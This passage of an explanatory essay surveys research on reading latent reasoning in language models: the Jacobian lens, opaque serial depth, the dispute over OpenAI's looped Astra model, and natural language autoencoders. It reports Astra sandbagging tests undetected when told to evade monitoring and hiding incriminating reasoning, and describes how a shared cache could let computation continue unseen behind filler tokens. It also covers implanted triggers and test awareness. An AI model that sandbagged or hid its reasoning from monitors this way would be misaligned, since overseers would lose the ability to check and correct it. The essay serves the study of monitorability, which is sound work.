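A training experiment gives some support to the link with output. Researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to write reflections on ethical principles. In later tests without interruptions, its dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. Training the model to write these reflections therefore changed the concepts it used even when it wasn't writing them. On a second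 test of deception, the deletion undid only part of the improvement, so other changes also contributed.

### Other models

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He also found tokens that seem to express an operation. For example, Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" become active on ambiguous sentences, and preliminary tests suggest they affect how the model interprets those sentences. Like Gemma's "lack", these tokens look odd but stand for ordinary ideas.

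Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an online demonstration, shows "spiders" as the top entry when a Qwen model answers the question about webs. It has since added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the method failed on that much older and smaller model, which many experiments on latent reasoning use. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a poorer workspace or none, so their findings on Claude can't be assumed to hold for Coconut or CODI.

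### From one forward pass to many latent steps

The result extends to latent reasoning only if word-like content survives from one step to the next. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds lasting, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way up the network. Above that, the vectors turn into predictions of the next token. Coconut takes its latent thoughts from the top of the network and feeds them in at the bottom, so they come from above the layers where this content would be. Later steps could still retrieve the content from those layers through attention.

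Some of Claude's attention heads specialise in moving word-like content between positions. In one test, researchers inserted the direction for a word such as "lightning" and asked the model what thought it detected. When they disabled the 1% of heads most specialised for moving this content, correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. A continuous-thought model would need similar heads, or a way to keep word-like content intact as it passes through the top and bottom layers.

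The directions would also have to keep their meaning. Researchers compute the lens from ordinary text, but a model in latent mode may process vectors unlike any that text produces. Researchers would need to include latent steps in the average and check that swapping "spider" for "ant" has the same effect at the fortieth step as at the second. The study that read "Tokyo" from Huginn's loops is a start, but a readable answer doesn't show that the model reached it through word-like steps.

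Practice may be a more serious obstacle. The J-space matters when a model has to pass a result to whichever operation the question calls for, but models bypass it on well-practised tasks such as line breaking. A model that trains in latent mode on arithmetic alone gets so much practice at a narrow task that its steps might become as automatic as line breaking, with each one passing results to the next in a format that only those steps use. Training on varied problems would make this less likely, because the same intermediate result would have to serve many purposes.

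The swap test for telling a mixture from a new unit would work here too, with one addition. Researchers would swap everything in a latent thought except its word-like part, and hold that part fixed in later steps. If the swap still had a large effect, the model would be reasoning with something its vocabulary doesn't capture.

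## The argument that latent chains are no more alien than deep forward passes

Findings about single forward passes would carry over to latent reasoning more easily if a latent chain were just a longer forward pass. Many people think it is, and they draw a conclusion about alien concepts from it:

1. A latent chain is a forward pass that goes through the network more than once.
2. An ordinary forward pass already computes in vectors, without words.
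3. Anything in a latent chain that words can't express could therefore occur in an ordinary forward pass too.
4. So latent reasoning adds no new kind of strangeness.

The argument was circulating on forums by early 2025. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes Coconut's vectors as "essentially part of an extended forward pass" and infers that they are about as hard to translate as any other vector inside a transformer. The post considers this a problem, because nobody can reliably translate those vectors either, and urges developers to keep latent reasoning out of frontier models.

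*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, repeats the point that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. This comparison can also reassure, because looped networks shouldn't cause alarm if ordinary networks of equal depth haven't.

The argument is only that latent chains and deep forward passes are similar kinds of computation, so it can support the conclusion that both are harmless or that both are opaque. Which conclusion is right depends on what ordinary forward passes contain. The evidence on that is mixed, since Claude relies on word-like representations for some tasks but not for others.

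### Counting layers

If a four-layer network runs layers 2 and 3 three times before it emits a token, the vector goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. That is eight steps, as many as in an ordinary eight-layer network.

Layers can be counted the same way for a chain of latent thoughts. With six thoughts, Coconut makes seven passes in a row, one for each thought and one for the answer. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so seven passes come to 84 layers.

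| Model | What it repeats | Layers in a row before it writes a token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-layer example | Middle two layers, three times | 8 |
| GPT-2 Small, answering at once | Nothing | 12 |
| GPT-2 Small with Coconut, six thoughts | All layers, seven times | 84 |
| Huginn | Four core layers, 32 times | 132 |
| GPT-2 Small with Coconut, 1,000 thoughts (hypothetical) | All layers, 1,001 times | 12,012 |

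Coconut's whole chain for Carmen's puzzles is shorter than the computation Huginn does for a single token. The first premise is therefore hard to dispute for the small models that researchers have examined most closely. It is easier to dispute for the last row. Coconut's design sets no limit on the number of thoughts, so the chain can be as long as a developer allows, and nobody has read the contents of a chain anywhere near that long.

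### Serial depth

Layers are a crude unit of depth, because one layer may do much more than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a finer one. It breaks a network down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because the first step adds four pairs, the second adds the results in two pairs, and the third adds the last pair.

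Opaque serial depth is the longest such path that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. For a model with $L$ layers, vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, it grows in proportion to

$$L\,(\log T + \log D)$$

if the model writes its reasoning down. If the model instead produces $T_{\mathrm{cot}}$ unreadable latent thoughts, it grows in proportion to

$$L\,T_{\mathrm{cot}}\,(\log T + \log D).$$

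Only the second formula multiplies the depth by the number of reasoning steps. In the first, the length of the text hardly matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate depths of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 operations to the smaller model's depth and 20 to the larger one's. (These are upper limits, because someone might find a shallower circuit that computes the same function.)

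Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a slightly different set of operations and give a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17\big).$$

For GPT-2 Small, with vectors of 768 numbers and a text of 1,024 tokens, this gives a depth of 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804 per pass. Coconut's six thoughts take seven passes, for a total depth of about 5,600. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Coconut's total is about a third of that figure, but a thousand thoughts would have a depth about 47 times as large as that figure.

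A model's calculated depth depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that vocabulary projection might make latent thoughts readable, but assume for their calculation that it doesn't. If all six of Coconut's thoughts counted as readable, its depth would drop from 84 layers back to 12. If only the two that decode to 30 and 40 counted, it would still be 60, because attention lets the computation bypass them.

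Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned to produce it from human-made material, its meaning comes from that training, and the developers haven't converted it into a code for some other kind of data. They don't judge the content, so reasoning that turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts as readable. This lets a company work out a model's depth before training it, which is useful for deciding what to build. But o3's baffling "overshadow" then counts as readable text, while a latent thought that plainly decodes to 30 doesn't. Depth measures how much reasoning a model has room to do without writing, but it doesn't show whether that reasoning uses human concepts.

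### The reports about Astra

The extended-forward-pass argument became a public dispute in September 2026. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. The report cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

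Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra uses loops. His reply relies on the reassuring version of the argument, which holds that it makes no difference whether depth comes from loops or extra layers.

Some coverage made Astra sound more like Coconut than it probably is. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, writes that a looped transformer produces natural language only in its final answer. But a looped model normally emits a token after each set of loops, and those tokens can form an ordinary written chain of thought.

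Better informed critics accepted the depth figure but objected to what it left out. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI might have chosen a low number of loops that it could easily raise. Adding layers to an ordinary network requires more training, whereas Huginn could run with 64 loops after being trained with around 32. Greenblatt also asked whether the design makes it natural to add many more loops in the next model. So far, published models seem to be moving toward fewer loops. According to an AI-written literature summary in the forum post, Ouro uses four loops, and Loopie, a larger model from July 2026, uses two.

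Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected competitors to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

The researcher Geoffrey Irving challenged the idea that a modest limit on depth offers much protection. Specialists in circuit complexity had told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. The forum post gives some support to this. According to the post, multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the length of task that a model can complete without a chain of thought. If that held generally, doubling the layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold. The post's author isn't confident in the figure and expects loops to add less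 than new layers do.

The comparison also depends on using GPT-4 as the baseline. Sheffield and colleagues, including Greenblatt, think OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessor.

OpenAI has since published a good deal about Astra's behaviour but little about its design. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but does not name an architecture. In November, Sheffield and colleagues were still relying on press reports and Pachocki's post.

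OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally capable models that differ in depth.

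The dispute is about how much Astra can work out without writing it down. Neither side has offered evidence about whether Astra's loops use familiar concepts, so the case can't settle the third premise.

### What a written token does

Suppose a model needs an idea that takes 500 steps to build, each depending on the one before. A single pass through twelve layers can't build it. An ordinary model could do so only by writing down intermediate results, so a reader would at least see the parts. A latent chain could build the same idea without writing down any of them. The third premise therefore fails as a general claim, because a long chain can form ideas that take too many steps for a single pass.

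Greater depth lets a model carry out more dependent steps, but it doesn't by itself make the contents of those steps strange. Liang and Pan's chains of up to 31 multiplications need many such steps, and every intermediate result is an ordinary whole number.

Later concepts can also build on earlier ones. Suppose a model sorts problems into types that no one has named, then sorts the relations between those types, and so on. If it writes its reasoning, it has to put each type into tokens before later passes can build on it from the first layer up. A latent chain doesn't have that requirement. A commenter on the forum post expects AI systems that learn continually to accumulate inventions in this way, until even text written in standard tokens no longer helps with translation. I don't think having many levels is enough to make concepts alien. Mathematics also has many levels of definitions,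 and students learn them one level at a time. But if people couldn't learn one of the levels, they would probably struggle with everything above it.

Writing a token forces a model to put an intermediate result into a code it shares with human text, though only loosely, since a model can use words oddly. This sharing depends on where the token's meaning comes from, not just on whether the token belongs to a fixed list. Sheffield and colleagues consider models opaque if they reason in newly added tokens with no prior meaning, even though each token is as discrete as a word.

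Tokens also limit how far unwritten reasoning can go, because in an ordinary transformer only a token can carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom. Looping can remove this limit even when each token gets only a few loops. To save memory, Huginn's developers let later loops overwrite the cached results of earlier ones. If a model runs ten loops per token but has cache space for five, the sixth loop's results replace the first loop's. The next token's first loop then reads what the sixth loop computed for the previous token, so the content has moved back five loops without passing through a token. Sheffield and colleagues note that with this kind of shared cache, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The model could in principle write only filler while the real computation continued in the cache. Pachocki's post doesn't mention how Astra's cache works.

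### Running the same layers again

Looping might make a model's internal representations easier to read. In an ordinary network, layer 6 only has to process what layer 5 produces, so the format can change from one layer to the next. In a looped network, the first layer has to process the last layer's output on each loop, so some format has to work across many loops. Someone who learned to read that format at the second loop might still be able to read it at the fortieth.

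The forum post suggests that a 32-layer model run twice would be slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer model, because reusing the same weights restricts what the network can compute. This is a plausible guess, but a network with fewer distinct layers may also use each one for more purposes, which would make the layers harder to interpret.

A code can be stable without resembling words. The same few layers write the vectors and read them back, so training can settle on any format that works for those layers. In Huginn, one layer's output looked like nonsense but turned out to contain ordinary digits. Other looped models might use an equally stable format to hold contents that no one recognises.

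### How training shapes a long chain

Training adjusts a network by working backwards from its errors. In a model that writes out its steps, this process stops at each sampled token, because sampling is a discrete choice with no gradient. Reinforcement learning can make a written step more or less likely, but it mostly selects among steps the model already produces, which derive from human text.

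Training on latent thoughts has no such stopping point, so it can push a vector in directions that don't correspond to any word. This is why Sheffield and colleagues don't count a step as readable if training has adjusted it in this way, even if it looks like text.

Defenders of the argument can reply that the layers inside an ordinary pass are under the same kind of pressure, since training runs back through all twelve layers of GPT-2 and moves their vectors freely. That is true, but an ordinary model also has to make a plausible next word likely at the end of every pass. Sheffield and colleagues say this is why a transformer's written output stays readable, however freely training shapes its middle layers. If a chain of a thousand thoughts is trained only on its final answer, the model faces this check once in a thousand passes. The steps of a long chain therefore have much more room to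 drift from human text than the layers of a single pass do.

Deep computation doesn't always drift away from human concepts, though. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many steps, passing vectors from each step to the next along with the draft. Sheffield and colleagues classify it as a high-depth model, yet *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought. The study warns that other kinds of training, such as heavy reinforcement learning on results alone, could make a model's vectors much more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading vectors can fully replace written reasoning, and predict that these tools will become less effective on larger models.

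The argument is right that latent chains and forward passes share a medium, since both consist of vectors that pass from layer to layer. For a chain as short as Coconut's, the comparison is a good guide to how hard the vectors are to read. But it is unreliable for predicting what a chain of thousands of steps would contain, because such a chain could contain ideas that no single pass could build, and training ties it to words at far fewer points.

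Researchers could test this by training the same network with chains of 6, 60 and 600 latent thoughts on problems that need that many steps, and checking at each length what share of the reasoning people can identify and confirm with causal tests. If that share held steady, the argument would extend to long chains. If it fell, researchers would still have to find out whether the unidentified steps were alien or just hard to decode.

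## Translating latent states into text

A latent step that looks like nonsense may make sense with a better translator. Vocabulary projection returns single tokens, but a trained translator can write whole sentences about a vector, including how its parts relate to each other. If those sentences preserve the information that later computation uses, then the step can be expressed in language. However, it is hard to be sure that the sentences are based on the vector at all.

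### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars had to reach their destinations without colliding, and neither could see the other. The researchers wanted to translate the vectors into human phrases, but instead of a dictionary they had only records of people playing the same games.

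The obvious method is to look up what people say in the situations where the agents send a given vector. This can go wrong because several different statements can be true of one situation. Suppose an agent sends a certain vector whenever its car is at a crossing, whichever way it is going. Half the cars there are heading north and half south, and people state their direction 80% of the time and their location 20% of the time. In these situations they say "going north" 40% of the time and "at the crossing" only 20%, so the method picks a direction. But a listener who hears "going north" learns nothing about where the car is, while a listener who gets the vector learns only that. (These figures are invented.)

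Andreas and colleagues instead compare what a listener would believe after each message. If $P(x \mid m)$ is the probability that a listener gives to situation $x$ after message $m$, the best translation of a vector $z$ is the phrase

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \sum_{x} P(x \mid z)\,\log\frac{P(x \mid z)}{P(x \mid t)}.$$

The sum is zero when the phrase and the vector lead to the same beliefs, and grows as the beliefs diverge. In the example, "at the crossing" scores zero even though people rarely say it. Andreas and colleagues prove that if the beliefs nearly match, a listener who acts rationally on the translation loses little reward.

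This is close to the standard of a faithful paraphrase, except that it compares a listener's beliefs instead of the model's outputs. But the method chooses from a fixed set of phrases, even if none fits, and it compares beliefs only about situations the researchers listed. If the vector also carried information about the car's fuel, and fuel wasn't on the list, "at the crossing" would still score zero.

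### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder writes its own descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained these systems at Anthropic for three Claude models. The process has four steps:

1. They take a hidden state $h$ from one layer, about two thirds of the way up the network, and scale it to length one.
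2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of a word's embedding, with a prompt asking what the vector means. It writes a description $t$ made up of a few short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads $t$, without seeing $h$ or the original input, and outputs a vector $r(t)$.
4. Training reduces the error $\lVert h - r(t) \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor come closer to $h$.

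This objective does not require English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a passage would be thinking about. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

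$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - r(t) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on the summaries alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training gives 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions therefore lose 20 to 40% of the variance, as well as the vector's original length. It is unclear how much useful content they lose, because variance is a poor measure of usefulness. In the toy case of the smudged page, the nameless feature $g$ makes up only about 15% of the vector's squared length, yet it sometimes determines the answer. The small word-like part of Claude's hidden states sometimes does too. A reconstruction that scored 0.8 could miss content of either kind, or only noise.

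### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model pick out the checkable claims about the input text and judge whether the text supported them. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details, according to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions.

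True claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more, though this effect was too noisy to verify individual claims.

This check compares a description with the input rather than the vector. For the question about the animal that spins webs, a grader would mark "the text is about a spider" as false, even though it would describe the vector well. The check also can't settle claims about what the model plans or believes, which auditors care about most.

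Researchers disagree on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) used the same kind of training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but included more unsupported detail.

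Chen attributes part of the growth in invented detail to rewarding the reconstructor's single best guess of the vector, because descriptions with different meanings can earn the same reward. Suppose a vector moves in proportion to a number of minutes. "Either 30 or 50, equally likely" and "about 40, give or take 10" both lead the reconstructor to guess the vector for 40 minutes, with the same average squared error. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of vectors that fit a description. It kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in invented detail.

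### Whether the rebuilt vector does the same work

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its state at the line break already mentions rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the description's rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones and rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's state changed the rhyme about half the time.

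Replacing the state outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Adding the difference between two rebuilt vectors is the easier test, because errors common to both cancel out. If a description is a faithful paraphrase, it would also have to pass a harder test: when researchers replace the original vector with one rebuilt from the unedited description, the model's predictions should stay the same. The failed replacement in Opus 4.6 gives some reason to doubt that the descriptions would pass.

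The descriptions aren't strictly lossy summaries, because a summary has to be true and they can be false. Their recurring themes come closer, and Anthropic reads the descriptions for those themes. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. Behavioural equivalence doesn't apply, since each description explains a single state and doesn't try to answer the questions put to the model.

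Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies a vector, as "state 39" did in the toy case, but not that the text describes what the vector does. Their best example is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. This suspicion appears in the descriptions more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. But a state that only registered artificial-sounding prompts would show the same pattern.

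### When the translator solves the problem

A translator that is itself a capable language model can add its own reasoning. Suppose a hidden state for Carmen's puzzles contains only the numbers 3, 10, 5 and 8. The translator could do the arithmetic and write "the total is 70 minutes", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original model had calculated the total.

Reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor has the same layers that produced the vector. If the description just repeated Carmen's question, the reconstructor could process it as the model did and arrive at nearly the same vector. The definition of a faithful paraphrase does not allow $r$ access to the question, but a description that quotes the question provides it anyway, and would score very well without describing any reasoning.

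Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some verbatim quotation, but they point out that their longer inputs cannot be copied in full because descriptions are limited to fewer than 500 tokens. That limit would not prevent full copying of grade-school word problems, which are much shorter.

One way to test for copying is to look for content in the descriptions that the input doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. Copying can't explain this, but the translator might have guessed the word from the hints.

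In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from a hidden state and a second, frozen model to answer questions about the reconstruction. An auditor can then inspect the reconstruction before the second model adds any reasoning. Because the method aims to recover the input, it is less suited to finding reasoning steps that the input doesn't contain.

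### English as a private code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could also come to use English words with meanings that only they share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes should break a code hidden in the wording, but they made the reconstructions only slightly worse. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) likewise found that having an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions did little harm.

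These tests can't detect a code made of false claims, because a false claim stays false when translated into French. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false but related to the passage. After reinforcement learning, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder that started from normal summaries, and 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The paper calls claims "implausible" if they are false of the input text, since nobody knows what is true of the vector. Even for the normal autoencoder, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

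Training removed text that carried no information. The sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" was added to every summary, and it disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of training. But false claims remain if they vary with the vector in a way the reconstructor can learn.

The result may depend less on a code than it seems. Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even when told to lie, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which deals with the last word, still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. A few true statements may therefore account for most of the score. The experiment also used one fairly small model and little data. But the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more plausible claims than the authors' own and scored lower, at 0.61, so the score is a poor guide to truth.

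Denamganaï tested how well reconstruction can separate a true description from a false one. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched a vector to its own description rather than to one from another conversation. When the alternative was a similar description with one false claim, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance given the 35 cases. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, but many contain errors, so one more may not have made them noticeably worse. Even so, the reconstructor does little to help a reader judge whether a particular sentence is right.

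### A model that decodes its own latent thoughts

Translators built for latent reasoning can learn from written solutions, which natural language autoencoders don't have. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, to reason with three latent thoughts and translate them itself. Their method, SELR, feeds the final hidden state back into the model, as Coconut does. In a second training task, the model receives a latent thought without the image or the question and must write the corresponding part of the reference solution: a summary of the problem, a caption for the image, or the reasoning.

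The second task also improved the answers. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 61.5% without it and 63.3 to 63.7% with it, compared with 62.9% for the original model. On GSM8k, a version based on Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.5%, below the 64.1% for written reasoning. Like SIM-CoT, the method gains accuracy by tying latent thoughts to human text.

Withholding the image and the question is a sensible precaution, since it keeps the translator from using them to solve the problem. The translator could still solve the problem from a latent thought that merely stored the question.

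Zhao and colleagues argue that the translation is faithful because the same weights do both the reasoning and the explaining. Claude is a counterexample, since it uses the same weights to add and to explain how it adds, yet its explanation is inaccurate.

Their main measurement is also less favourable than they suggest. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how well the decoded text agreed with the model's final answer. In the best version, the average was 0.53 for correct answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, which they interpret as a sign of genuine reasoning content. But a faithful translation of mistaken reasoning should lead to the mistaken answer, so agreement should be high in both cases. The low score for wrong answers suggests that the text often fails to explain the model's errors. The decoded text may be a lossy summary, but similarity and agreement scores can't show that the answer depends on what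 the text describes. The modest agreement is also evidence against behavioural equivalence.

### Latent thoughts from flow matching

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* presents FLaRe, a model whose latent thoughts are translatable by design. An encoder first learns to compress written equations into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to turn those vectors back into equations. A second model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, then learns to produce such vectors from a question. Its training method, flow matching, teaches it which direction to move a noisy vector. The model starts from random noise and refines all eight vectors together, usually in 20 steps, before it answers. FLaRe answers 59.1% of GSM8k questions correctly.

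In its final version, the decoded equations contained every intermediate result of the reference solution, in order, on 48.6% of questions. Random numbers passed this test 0.1% of the time. The true rate of readable thoughts may be higher, because the test counts correct solutions that use different steps as failures. Vocabulary projection gave 38.5% for CODI's latent thoughts and 19.1% for Coconut's.

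The study then tested whether the model's answers depend on its thoughts, using pairs of questions that differ in one number. For example, if Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, he will be 21 in three years, but if Ann is 8, he will be 19. The researchers ran the model on the second question, inserted the resulting thought into its run on the first, and checked whether it answered 19. The table covers the pairs in which the change affects an intermediate result.

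| Model | Decoded thought shows the inserted question's values | Answer matches the inserted question | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLaRe | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

FLaRe often failed to follow the inserted thought because the thought contained a mistake. On pairs where it could answer both questions correctly on its own, it followed the thought 76.1% of the time across all types of change. CODI's answers followed the inserted thought nearly as often as FLaRe's in the table, but its decoded tokens usually didn't show the values responsible, which were evidently in a form that vocabulary projection missed.

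FLaRe's decoder can write equations from the latent thought alone, or full sentences from the thought and the question together. Only the equations are good evidence about the thought, because a decoder given the question can solve it itself. The accuracy results support this. The decoded text was correct more often than the model's own answer, by 13.5 percentage points in a version trained only to decode into sentences with the question provided, and by 7 points in a version trained only to decode into equations. Even without the question, a three-billion-parameter decoder may correct errors made by a one-billion-parameter model.

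Of all these translations, FLaRe's equations are the strongest candidate for a lossy summary with causal support. They aren't behaviourally equivalent to the model, since on GSM8k their answers were right 62.6% of the time and the model's own answers 59.1%. Researchers could easily test whether they are faithful paraphrases, because the encoder already turns equations back into vectors. They could decode a thought, encode the resulting equations, insert the new vectors and see whether the answer stays the same.

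These favourable results provide little evidence about what latent reasoning would look like without human supervision. FLaRe's latent space comes from compressing human-style equations, so its latent states had to use familiar units from the start.

### What a residue would prove

Whatever a translator fails to recover is a residue, $h - r(t)$. Researchers could test it by swapping it between problems, like the leftovers of a word list. For problems A and B, they would replace A's hidden state with

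$$h'_A = r(t_A) + \big(h_B - r(t_B)\big),$$

which combines the described part of A with the undescribed part of B. If the model's answer shifts towards B's answer more than it does with a random vector of the same length, later computation uses something that the text left out.

Such a residue would show that this translator, with this length limit, missed something the model uses, but not that the missing content is alien. The text may be too short, or the reconstructor too weak to rebuild the vector from a good description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable" for the model. A model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, even when other tools can detect it, and that trigger could be an ordinary phrase.

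In FLaRe, what the translation left out has a mundane explanation. After a single refinement step, the model answered 56.7% of questions correctly, but the decoded equations gave the right answer on only 36.6%. So on at least 20% of questions, the model was right but the decoded equations were wrong. The model could answer some of these from the question alone, since it scored 39.3% with no latent thought. For the rest, it seems to have used rough thoughts that the decoder couldn't yet read. After 20 steps, the decoded text was right slightly more often than the model.

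The absence of a residue would also prove less than it seems to. The autoencoder trained on false summaries left almost no more variance unexplained than the normal one, even though nearly all its descriptions were wrong. Even a perfect reconstruction could come from a private code for concepts that nobody understands.

Like any undecoded vector, a residue that affects answers would be a candidate for an alien abstraction only if longer descriptions, better translators and teaching all failed. Researchers could test teaching by showing people many problems, telling them how the residue affected each answer, and asking them to predict its effect on new problems. If people learned to predict this reliably, the residue would contain a teachable concept that the translators had failed to put into words.
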